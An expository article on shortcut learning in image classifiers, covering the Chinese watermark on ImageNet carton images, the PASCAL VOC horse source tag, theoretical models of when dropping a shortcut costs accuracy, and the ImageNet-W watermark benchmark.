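# Shortcuts in ImageNet: watermarks, invisible image traces and the accuracy of human-like classification

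## ImageNet, shortcuts and human-like classification

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, which are programs that name the object in a picture. Since 2012, the leading classifiers have been deep neural networks, layered mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs match the labels. Any pattern in the pixels that predicts the label helps the network match it, whether or not the pattern belongs to the object. If a photographer stamps a logo on every picture of a horse, the logo predicts the label nearly as well as the horse does. Researchers call a pattern like this logo a shortcut. Shortcuts cast some doubt on accuracy figures, because part of a high score may come from using cues that nobody would count as recognising the object. If so, a model limited to the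 cues people use should score lower.

### The dataset and its measures

Most work on shortcuts in ImageNet concerns the 1,000-class set behind the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain that the organisers took the classes from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups from general to specific. They chose the classes so that none contains another. The list has stayed the same since 2012 and is very fine-grained in places, with 120 classes for breeds of dog.

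For each class, the organisers entered the WordNet synonyms into several image search engines. To find more pictures, they also searched with the name of the parent category added, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then read a definition and judged whether each candidate picture contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and the organisers required more votes for difficult classes such as Burmese cats. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five labelling errors.

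But the workers only had to say whether the object was in the picture, and their instructions were to accept pictures regardless of clutter. A photograph of a carton with a seller's watermark across it would therefore qualify, and nothing in the procedure would flag that one class had far more watermarks than the others. The Chinese watermarks later found in the set probably came from the Chinese-language queries, though that is an inference from the procedure.

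The set has 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers do not publish the test labels, so researchers usually report results on the validation set, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out. The organisers collected the validation images separately from the training images, using the same method.

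The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first answer is the dataset's label:

$$\text{top-1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of image $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's first answer, and the bracket equals 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. The contest came to rank entries by a more lenient measure, in which the right label can be any of five answers, because each image has one label even if it shows several things. A picture of a strawberry and an apple may have only the label "strawberry", and the answer "apple" then counts as wrong under top-1 accuracy.

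The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a single image accounts for 2 percentage points of its class's accuracy and 0.002 points of overall accuracy. A shortcut that helps with only one class can add at most 0.1 points overall, even if the model would get every image of that class wrong without it. If shortcuts add several points to ImageNet accuracy, they must therefore help with dozens of classes.

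### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Of all the rules that could turn images into labels, only some fit the training images. Fewer also work on new images from the same source, and fewer still work on images that differ systematically from the training set. They call a rule that works on all three kinds of image the intended solution, while a shortcut works only on the first two.

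Their toy example uses stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network learned to sort them and did well on new images with the same layout. When the experimenters put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned to sort by location. Sorting by shape or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would have given the same answers on the training images and on any test images with the same layout, so accuracy on those images can't show which rule the network learned.

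An *in-distribution test* uses images gathered in the same way as the training images. The ImageNet validation set is one, because its images came from the same kind of searches and the same kind of voting. If a watermark predicts a class in the training images, it most likely predicts it in the validation images too, and a model that depends on it scores higher. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, give this as the reason shortcuts so often go unnoticed in ordinary model development. A *shifted test* removes, adds or changes some cue, which can expose a shortcut if the altered images still have a correct label. Geirhos and colleagues point out that testing a photograph classifier on white noise would also be a shift, but it would be useless.

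Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the decision rule and "shortcut feature" for the cue it relies on. Hinns and Martens call the cue itself a shortcut, which is more convenient. In this sense, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change, because it is not part of what makes the object that object. Deciding what is part of the object takes human judgement, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. A watermark is clearly not part of a carton, but texture is harder to judge. Elephant skin does belong to elephants, people can see it, and it is a good guide in ordinary photographs. Yet a network that labels a cat "elephant" because someone has given the cat elephant skin has made a mistake, and Geirhos and colleagues treat this as a case of shortcut learning.

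### The horse and the source tag

The best-known real case comes from PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller contest than ImageNet, with 20 classes and 9,963 images in its 2007 dataset. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on that dataset. The first used Fisher vectors, a technique that predates the rise of deep networks. It summarises the statistics of small patches across the image and uses the summary as input to a simple linear classifier. The second was a deep network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC.

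The Fisher-vector classifier and the network performed almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60%. Average precision is higher when a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them. The gap was much wider across all 20 classes, where the Fisher-vector classifier scored 59.99% and the network 72.12%.

To find out what each classifier was using, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the classifier's score for "horse" and works backwards through the computation, dividing the score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score has been divided among the pixels. The pixels' shares are then shown as a heatmap. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the source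 of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. PASCAL VOC's images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the horse pictures in particular very often had a copyright mark.

A heatmap only suggests what matters, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures to check. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer labelled it "horse". The classifier did label a picture of a sports car on a meadow "horse" after they pasted the tag onto it. Removing the tag from the horse photograph did not change the network's answer.

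The two scores can't show how many points the tag was worth. The methods differ in almost everything, and four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of the untagged pictures came from show-jumping events, where the classifier could use the hurdles instead. The classifier also matched the network on chairs and sofas, so near-equal scores alone aren't evidence of a tag. The edits do establish that the classifier depended on the tag and that the test score didn't reveal this. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, had already drawn that lesson from the same tag four years earlier, some eight years after the dataset appeared.

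The case also complicates the idea that shortcuts improve accuracy. The network was the more accurate of the two, even though it did not depend on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute this partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied and has overlapping classes such as zebra and sorrel (a chestnut horse). But the network still used shortcuts. Before training, the researchers had padded each picture to a square by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output for that class.

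Much of the literature calls this the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions, and could not answer without seeing a face. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the Clever Hans effect and shortcuts as the same thing.

### Three sorts of cue

Humans can see some shortcuts, although people sometimes describe shortcuts in general as cues that are invisible to humans. Anyone who looks at the corner of the photograph can read the source tag. People can also see the Chinese watermarks that Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, link to "carton" and several other ImageNet classes, but they disregard a watermark when they name the object.

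Backgrounds are a different kind of shortcut, because people see them and partly use them. Cows usually stand on grass, and a network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach or may label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. People also respond faster when an object appears in its expected surroundings. Geirhos and colleagues describe the difference between people and networks as one of degree, because removing the context harms human answers much less. Background correlations can also hold outside the dataset, whereas a tag on a horse picture is there only because of who happened to upload it. Boats are usually on water, so a classifier that uses water will be right about most boats elsewhere too. The Fisher-vector classifier scored a respectable 70.88% on boats, mainly by using the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

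"Invisible to humans" properly fits only the third sort, which covers traces of the camera or of JPEG compression, and fine pixel patterns that people do not normally notice. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that such patterns can strongly predict the label, and that changes too small to see can alter them enough to change a network's answer. The blue padding around the aeroplanes is a borderline case, because it is easy to see in the padded image but absent from the original photograph.

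These distinctions affect what a model loses when shortcuts are removed. People use background information to classify images but do not use watermark cues at all. Removing all background information would therefore make a model less like a person in that respect, and a resulting drop in accuracy would be weak evidence about human-like classification.

### What "human-like" can mean

"Human-like" also has several meanings. In one sense, a classifier is human-like if it uses the same features as people, meaning the parts and properties of an image that people use to name the object. The prediction that human-like models should score lower on ImageNet uses this sense. It is the hardest sense to check, because we can't tell from a model's answers which features it used. Heatmaps and edited images, as in the horse case, give partial evidence.

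A classifier can also be called human-like if it makes the same errors as people. This is a stricter comparison than accuracy, because two classifiers that each get 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images wrong both have 80% top-1 accuracy, but they might share all of those errors or none. Shared errors suggest shared features, but some photographs are blurred or badly labelled, and any observer will tend to get those wrong.

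"Human-like" can also mean that the classifier gives the same answers as people when the image changes. People still see a car in a photograph that has been shifted by a few pixels, rotated or given a little noise, but Geirhos and colleagues list studies in which each of these changes led networks to make errors. Networks have also labelled abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, where people would see no guitar. Stability under change is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that a classifier uses the same features as people. A classifier that recognises boats by the water would probably give the same answer after a mild blur, as a person would, but for a different reason.

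So evidence for one of these senses is not necessarily evidence for the others. Geirhos and colleagues warn against inferring a human-like strategy from human-like performance. They propose a rule adapted from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result. They also note that matching people is not always the goal. In medical imaging, for instance, one may want a system that improves on human judgement.

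Two questions remain: whether a model loses accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet validation set when researchers remove its shortcuts, and whether newer, higher-scoring models rely on shortcuts less than older ones. The answers may well differ by type of cue, since a model could depend less on watermarks but still depend on backgrounds or on traces that nobody has thought to look for.

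## Theory of when giving up a shortcut costs accuracy

The prediction that human-like models should score lower on ImageNet comes from a short argument about the best possible classifier. Write $H$ for the human-like features of an image, $S$ for a shortcut and $Y$ for the label. With only $H$ to go on, the best a classifier can do is give the label that is most common among images with that value of $H$. Averaged over all images, its accuracy is

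$$\text{acc}(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P(Y=y \mid H)\right]$$

With the shortcut as well, the best accuracy is

$$\text{acc}(H,S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_y P(Y=y \mid H,S)\right] \;\geq\; \text{acc}(H)$$

The inequality holds because any rule that uses $H$ alone is also a rule for $H$ and $S$ that ignores $S$. The best rule for both therefore can't be worse than the best rule for $H$ alone.

A shortcut improves accuracy only if it sometimes changes the best answer, and the gain can't exceed the error rate with human-like features alone, $1-\text{acc}(H)$. If people could name every object in ImageNet with certainty, a watermark would add nothing, however well it predicted the label. Classifiers often get cartons wrong, so a watermark can help more there than in an easy class.

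The argument compares two ideal classifiers on one kind of data. It applies to real models only if they have unlimited training data, are trained by a method that finds the best rule, and are tested on data from the training distribution.

### A worked example

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common. A cue that people can see agrees with the label 60% of the time. A mark appears on 40% of A images and on no B images, independently of the cue. Multiplying the probabilities gives the share of images with each combination of class, cue and mark. For instance, unmarked A images whose cue points to A make up 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18% of all images.

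| Mark | Cue points to | Class A | Class B | Best answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A | 12% | 0% | A | 12% |
| Yes | B | 8% | 0% | A | 8% |
| No | A | 18% | 20% | B | 20% |
| No | B | 12% | 30% | B | 30% |

The best classifier scores 12 + 8 + 20 + 30 = 70%, while the cue alone would give 60%. The two classes are almost equally likely only when an image is unmarked and its cue points to A. B is slightly more likely in that case because many A images have a mark and are counted elsewhere in the table. The best classifier therefore answers A when it finds a mark and B when it doesn't, and never uses the cue. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing simple baselines that lack the intended features, and a baseline given only the mark would expose the problem here by scoring the full 70%.

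Suppose someone removes the mark from every test image and keeps the classes equally common. The classifier then answers B every time and scores 50%, while a classifier that uses only the cue still scores 60%.

In the example, the finished classifier loses 20 points when the mark is removed from the test images, but a classifier trained without the mark scores only 10 points lower on ordinary images. The prediction about human-like models concerns the 10-point difference. Removing a cue from the test images without retraining the model measures how much the model depends on the cue, which can be much more than the accuracy lost by training without it.

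The source of the unmarked images also matters. If the tester picks them out of the original data, 50 of the 80 (62.5%) are B images, and always answering B is still more accurate than following the cue.

Small changes to the numbers alter the outcome. If the mark is on only 30% of A images, the close comparison reverses, 21% to 20%, and the best classifier uses the cue whenever there is no mark. It then scores 66% on ordinary images and 60% once the marks are gone, so compared with using the cue alone, the shortcut adds 6 points on ordinary images and loses none under the shift. The best classifier changes its rule when the mark is on a third of A images. The mark also adds less accuracy when the cue is better. If the cue is right 95% of the time and the mark is again on 40% of A images, the mark adds only one point, from the marked A images whose cue is wrong.

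### Too little data

With limited data, a classifier can learn patterns that happen to predict the label in the training images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) points out that in $N$ tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about $\sqrt{N}$. A standard classifier will give some weight to such chance imbalances. Removing such patterns can therefore raise accuracy.

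The same researchers found this effect with adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered by small worst-case changes. With few training examples, it improved accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, which may not count as unlimited data for telling similar dog breeds apart.

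### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-classifier argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Tsipras and colleagues built a model where the size can be calculated for non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by an unnoticeable change to the pixels.

In this model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One reliable feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Another $d$ weak features are each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

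With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d} = 0.03$, the reliable feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of any single weak feature is right only about 51.2% of the time, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features therefore beats the reliable feature by almost 5 points.

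Now let an adversary change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. That is enough to move the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the pooled answer becomes wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is either $+1$ or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after the adversary's worst change. The theorem puts a limit on it:

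$$\text{standard accuracy} \geq 1-\delta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{robust accuracy} \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches it.

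To prove the bound, let $e_1$ be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs whose reliable feature is right, and $e_2$ its error rate on those whose reliable feature is wrong. Its overall error is $p\,e_1 + (1-p)\,e_2$. Take an input of class $+1$ whose reliable feature is right. After the adversary's change, its weak features look like those of class $-1$, so it looks like an ordinary input of class $-1$ whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier must answer $+1$ to get the altered input right, but that answer would be an error on the ordinary input it resembles. The classifier therefore gets such altered inputs right at the rate $e_2$ and, by the same reasoning, the remaining ones at the rate $e_1$. Its robust accuracy against this adversary is $p\,e_2 + (1-p)\,e_1$. If the overall error is at most $\delta$, this sum is largest when all the errors fall on inputs whose reliable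 feature is wrong. Then $e_2 = \delta/(1-p)$, which gives the bound.

In the same model, Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier reduces the weight on every weak feature to zero, which lowers accuracy from over 99% under ordinary training to 95%. The proof assumes full knowledge of the distribution, so the loss isn't caused by a shortage of data. They suggest that people may score below models on some benchmarks for a similar reason, since the models may use brittle features that people are naturally insensitive to.

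However, the size of the loss depends on the model's assumption that the reliable feature is wrong for 5% of inputs and that only the weak features can correct it. If the reliable feature were always right ($p = 1$), there would be no trade-off. Unlike a watermark, the weak features continue to predict the label on every natural input and fail only when an adversary intervenes.

### Objections to the trade-off

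Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, accept that current methods of robust training lower test accuracy but dispute the cause. They argue that robustness and accuracy would conflict only if images of different classes were very close together. To check this, they measure the distance between real images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Restricted ImageNet, a subset that merges animal classes into broad groups such as dogs and birds, the closest training images from different groups were 0.18 apart, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. Adversaries in experiments on this dataset typically change pixels by up to 0.005.

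If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, changing an image by less than $r$ leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. A classifier that picks the nearest class is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to such changes. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap, so no such classifier exists. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

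The proof is sound, but it shows less about human-like features than it may seem to. Two photographs are 0.18 apart if even one pixel differs by that much, which is true of almost any two different photographs. The nearest-class rule also requires knowing every image that each class can contain, which no training set provides. And Restricted ImageNet puts all the dogs in one group, which removes many of the distinctions that people would find hard. The measurements are evidence against the idea that nearly identical images with different labels force a trade-off, but they don't show whether the features people use are enough to name every object.

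Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on the training methods, which fit the training images much better than the test images. On photographs of house numbers, they added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. One robust method scored 3.5 points below ordinary training without dropout, and 1.5 points below when both used it. This is decent evidence that part of the loss comes from the method, although dropout didn't remove all of it.

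Limited data may account for another part. Tsipras and colleagues describe a setting, analysed by Schmidt and co-workers in 2018, in which learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one, but a classifier can be both with enough data. In Tsipras and colleagues' own model, more data doesn't help. Experiments would have to determine which of the two is closer to ImageNet.

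*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that some of the altered inputs in the model are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. Its example is an input of class $+1$ whose reliable feature already points to $-1$. After the adversary changes the weak features, they point to $-1$ too, so it is hard to see why $+1$ should still be the right answer. The same problem arises when the reliable feature is right. With the numbers above, that feature gives odds of 19 to 1 for the original class, while typical altered weak features give odds of about 65 million to 1 against it, so anyone who could read all the features would say that the class had changed. The model describes a mistake only if the correct answer stays fixed while the weak features change, as it does when people judge a photograph whose pixels have changed imperceptibly.

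These objections challenge the size of the gap between $\text{acc}(H)$ and $\text{acc}(H,S)$ but don't affect the inequality itself. If robust features could in principle identify every image, as Yang and colleagues believe, the two accuracies would be equal, and any drop in accuracy would be due to flaws in training.

### Why training picks the simpler cue

Real training also falls short of the ideal because networks sometimes rely on a cue that predicts the label less well than another available cue. This can reverse the theory's prediction.

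Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the cue allows. A simple cue needs only one piece, a threshold with one class above it and the other below, while a complex cue whose classes alternate across seven bands needs six.

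In one of their experiments, a simple cue was right 95% of the time, while several seven-band cues were each right 100% of the time. The networks scored between 94% and 95% on new data. When the experimenters shuffled the simple cue among the examples, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were making no use of the perfect cues. The same networks were able to learn those cues, because they reached 100% when the experimenters left the simple cue out of the data.

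Here, giving up the shortcut raised accuracy on an in-distribution test by about 5 points. The best-classifier argument still holds, since the best classifier with all the cues would also score 100%, but training didn't find that classifier, even with an extensive search over training settings such as the learning rate.

They found the same preference with pictures. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always a zero above a car and a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs didn't change their answers. Yet one of those networks distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

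Shah and colleagues also prove that when a simple cue and a three-band cue both predict the label perfectly, training a network with one hidden layer favours the simple cue. If the input has $d$ features, the weight on the simple cue ends up larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that such demonstrations relied on partly artificial data because the field had no general definition of a feature. They rigorously define the bias for one-hidden-layer networks.

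Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the result extends to ordinary datasets, and the PASCAL VOC network that recognised horses without the source tag shows that networks don't always take the easiest cue. Still, the experiments by Shah and colleagues give a reason to be careful about using adversarial training to produce human-like features. On the artificial data, it made networks combine simple cues when several were available, but the networks still ignored the complex ones.

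### Predictivity and availability

Simplicity is one of several properties that make a cue easy to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). Even the best classifier may rely on a shortcut to some degree, so they measure bias by calculating how closely a network's answers follow the shortcut rather than the more predictive cue, then subtracting the same figure for the best classifier.

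In their artificial data, the better cue was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times stronger in the input, networks preferred the shortcut. Deeper networks were more biased toward it. Linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs, were much less biased than networks with the nonlinear steps that modern classifiers use.

A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks gives a condition for this. Let $a$ be a cue's strength in the input, and let $\mu$ measure its predictivity. The nonlinear network is more sensitive to the shortcut $s$ than to the core cue $c$ when

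$$a_s\,\mu_s > a_c\,\mu_c$$

A cue that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one right 85% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.04$. The less reliable cue therefore dominates once it is about 24% stronger in the input. The derivation relies on several approximations, so this figure is only a rough guide to real networks, but it shows how a modest advantage in availability could outweigh a real difference in reliability.

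Hermann and colleagues then used pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on test images where bird and background conflicted fell much further than it would for the best classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of the accuracy, which fits the idea that networks rely on backgrounds partly because they cover so many pixels. Bold watermarks that look alike across photographs may be highly available too, though these experiments didn't include any.

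### The XOR result

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how two cues compete during training. Each input consists of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR), and neither number predicts the label on its own. The third number is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a share $\lambda$ of cases.

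At the start of training, the network's weight on the shortcut grows exponentially and soon becomes much larger than its weight on the XOR rule. The network then gets most examples right by a wide margin. Because training adjusts a network mainly in response to examples it gets wrong or nearly wrong, its weight on the XOR rule almost stops growing. As $d$ increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on those where it disagrees. This happens even when the network has roughly as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

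The proof requires the exceptions to become rarer as $d$ grows, with $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. A classifier that uses only the shortcut has an in-distribution accuracy of $1-\lambda$, so the network in the theorem loses almost no accuracy on an ordinary test, even though it fails completely when the shortcut reverses. Removing the shortcut would gain very little in-distribution accuracy in this setting, compared with the 5 points in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

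When exceptions are more common, LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations suggest that the network does learn the XOR rule later in training. In a simplified analysis of a single unit, the weight on that rule grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions but only 0.09 when 1% are, so a network needs much longer to learn the rule when the shortcut is nearly perfect. Most of the PASCAL VOC horse pictures lacked the source tag, so the tag was far from a perfect shortcut and a network had plenty of examples from which to learn something else.

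In the simulations, the shortcut persists even after the network has learned XOR. Some units carry the XOR rule and others carry the shortcut, so in principle one could turn down only the shortcut units. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) found that shortcuts are harder to isolate in image networks. In one experiment, they blended a digit into the corner of small photographs so that it nearly always matched the label. They trained paired copies of a network, one on these pictures and one on pictures with random digits, and had the copies share some layers to see which layers caused the errors.

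The early and later layers both contributed, the early layers mostly by encoding the shortcut and the later layers by losing features that would have identified the object. Removing the watermark from a test image can't restore features the network has lost, so the network's score will understate what the same design could have learned from unmarked photographs.

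## Tests that add a watermark to every image

Much of what researchers know about ImageNet's best-known shortcut, a line of Chinese characters across photographs of cartons, comes from adding such characters to pictures that lack them. This gives two versions of each picture that differ only in the watermark. Removing a watermark is harder because the characters obscure the pixels beneath them.

### The marks on the cartons

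Anders, Weber and colleagues (*Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, 2019) came across the characters while examining VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet. They made a heatmap for each training image with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the source tag on the horse pictures. A program then grouped images of the same class whose heatmaps looked alike. If one group lies far from the rest, the network may be using a different cue for those images. A person then has to judge whether that cue belongs to the object. The carton images had Chinese characters across the centre and a line of Latin characters in the bottom right corner, neither of which belongs to the carton.

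Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) that the characters in the centre are the name of a carton factory or a contact there. The pictures are apparently sellers' advertisements. Li and colleagues suspect that cartons and watermarks appear together across the web, and they found similarly marked cartons in LAION, a far bigger collection of web images. In ImageNet, 43.8% of the carton training images have the watermark and a web address, according to *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (2023).

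The corner mark, from the trading site Alibaba, also appears in many other classes. It seems to have had little influence on the networks. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) explains that the edges of an image are usually cropped away before the network receives it. The experiments of Anders and colleagues fit this explanation. Adding the corner mark to every validation image barely affected accuracy, while adding the central characters reduced it more.

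### No marks in the validation set

Li and colleagues report that none of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark. Even if only a tenth of the training cartons had the mark, a random draw of 50 from the same pool would miss it entirely only about once in 200 tries. The training and validation cartons must therefore come from somewhat different sources, although the organisers gathered both by the same method. A shortcut in the training images is expected to work in the validation set too, but cartons are an exception.

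The watermark is the best-known shortcut in ImageNet, but it can't help a network recognize any carton in the validation set, which matters for the claim that shortcuts raise measured accuracy. A network that ignored it would lose nothing on that class and might even gain. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network often used for comparison, gets 48% of the validation cartons right, against 76% of all validation images. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to the missing watermark. That is plausible, since a network that has learned to use the watermark may have learned too little about plain boxes. But cartons also look much like crates, packets and envelopes, which are all ImageNet classes, so the score might be low anyway. Training a ResNet-50 without the watermarked cartons would show how much of the deficit is due to the watermark.

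Anders and colleagues continued training VGG-16 on 100 of the classes, blending the characters into images from all 100 so that the mark no longer indicated a carton. For comparison, they continued training another copy on unaltered images. The copy trained with the added characters did clearly better on marked validation images. Its accuracy on ordinary validation images did not visibly decline, although they had expected accuracy to fall when a network unlearns a shortcut. They found the same with other cues, such as the cutting pattern on pictures of jigsaw puzzles.

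For the carton mark, there was no reason to expect a decline if the validation images of cartons don't have it. The test was also weak for the other cues, because each of the 100 classes accounts for only one percentage point of accuracy. Even a large loss on jigsaw puzzles would hardly change the total.

### ImageNet-W

A heatmap is of limited use for the central watermark, because the characters lie on top of the carton and a bright region could correspond to either. Li and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-W by adding a watermark to every ImageNet validation image. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, in white characters at half opacity. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size, the font size is 36 pixels, so the six characters span almost the full width. They sit in a band covering about 15% of the image, though the strokes themselves cover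 much less.

The benchmark has two main measures. The IN-W Gap is the change in top-1 accuracy over all 1,000 classes when the watermark is added, and the Carton Gap is the rise in accuracy on the carton class alone:

$$\text{IN-W Gap} = \text{acc}_{\text{all}}(\text{marked}) - \text{acc}_{\text{all}}(\text{original})$$

$$\text{Carton Gap} = \text{acc}_{\text{carton}}(\text{marked}) - \text{acc}_{\text{carton}}(\text{original})$$

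A classifier that disregarded the watermark, as people do, would have a gap of zero on both.

Adding the watermark to every image lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Its accuracy on cartons rises by 40 points, from 48% to 88%. The network correctly labels cartons that it had called "cradle", "printer" or "modem", but it also labels a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark as "carton". The gain on cartons adds only 0.04 points to the overall score, because it comes from 20 images out of 50,000.

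Adding the watermark lowers accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across the models in the main comparison. The average Carton Gap is 26.7 points, which happens to match ResNet-50's overall loss. Every model loses accuracy overall but gains accuracy on cartons. Larger models and those trained on more data tend to lose less.

### Where the lost accuracy goes

The fall in ResNet-50's accuracy is probably too large to come mainly from the network mislabelling images as "carton". Li and colleagues found that adding the watermark raises the network's average probability for "carton" across all the validation images by 7.56 percentage points, from 0.07%. This hundredfold increase is strong evidence that the network links the characters with cartons, but accuracy falls by more than three times as many points.

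The comparison is not exact. The top class among 1,000 can have a probability well below 100%, so more than 7.6% of the images may have switched to "carton". But if carton answers caused the whole loss of accuracy, the images that switched would have an average carton probability of only about 28%, and none of the increase in carton probability could come from images the network already got wrong. That is possible but unlikely. The mismatch is wider for the average model, whose carton probability rises by 1.74 points while its accuracy falls by 10.7 points.

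The watermark might also hide the object, since it runs across the middle of the picture, where the object usually is. This seems to explain only a small part of the drop in accuracy. When Li and colleagues retrained just the last layer of ResNet-50, the drop was 25.4 points with ordinary training images but 5.8 points with random watermarks on the training images. The earlier layers were the same in both cases, so their output must still have contained enough information to identify most of the objects under the watermark.

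Two explanations remain for most of the loss. The characters may act as shortcuts for classes other than cartons, or they may disturb the network as any unfamiliar pattern would. Retraining would help in both cases, so its success doesn't distinguish between them.

Li and colleagues also tried six other texts on the same ResNet-50, which gives some idea of how much the particular characters matter.

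| Text of the watermark | Language | Loss of accuracy (points) | Carton Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shortcut", three times | Chinese | 26.64 | +40 |
| "one two three four five six" | Chinese | 6.12 | +22 |
| "shortcut" | Japanese | 2.66 | +18 |
| "shortcut", twice | Korean | 12.30 | +34 |
| "shortcut" | English | 6.39 | +8 |
| the letters a to l | English | 5.54 | +4 |
| "shortcut" | Arabic | 7.79 | +4 |

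They conclude that a watermark triggers the shortcut whatever its content, and suggest that the other texts have less effect because their characters have simpler shapes. The Korean result partly supports this, since Korean characters raise carton accuracy by 34 points although the training cartons have Chinese ones. But the Latin and Arabic texts raise it by only 4 to 8 points, or two to four images, so the characters apparently have to look at least roughly like those on the cartons.

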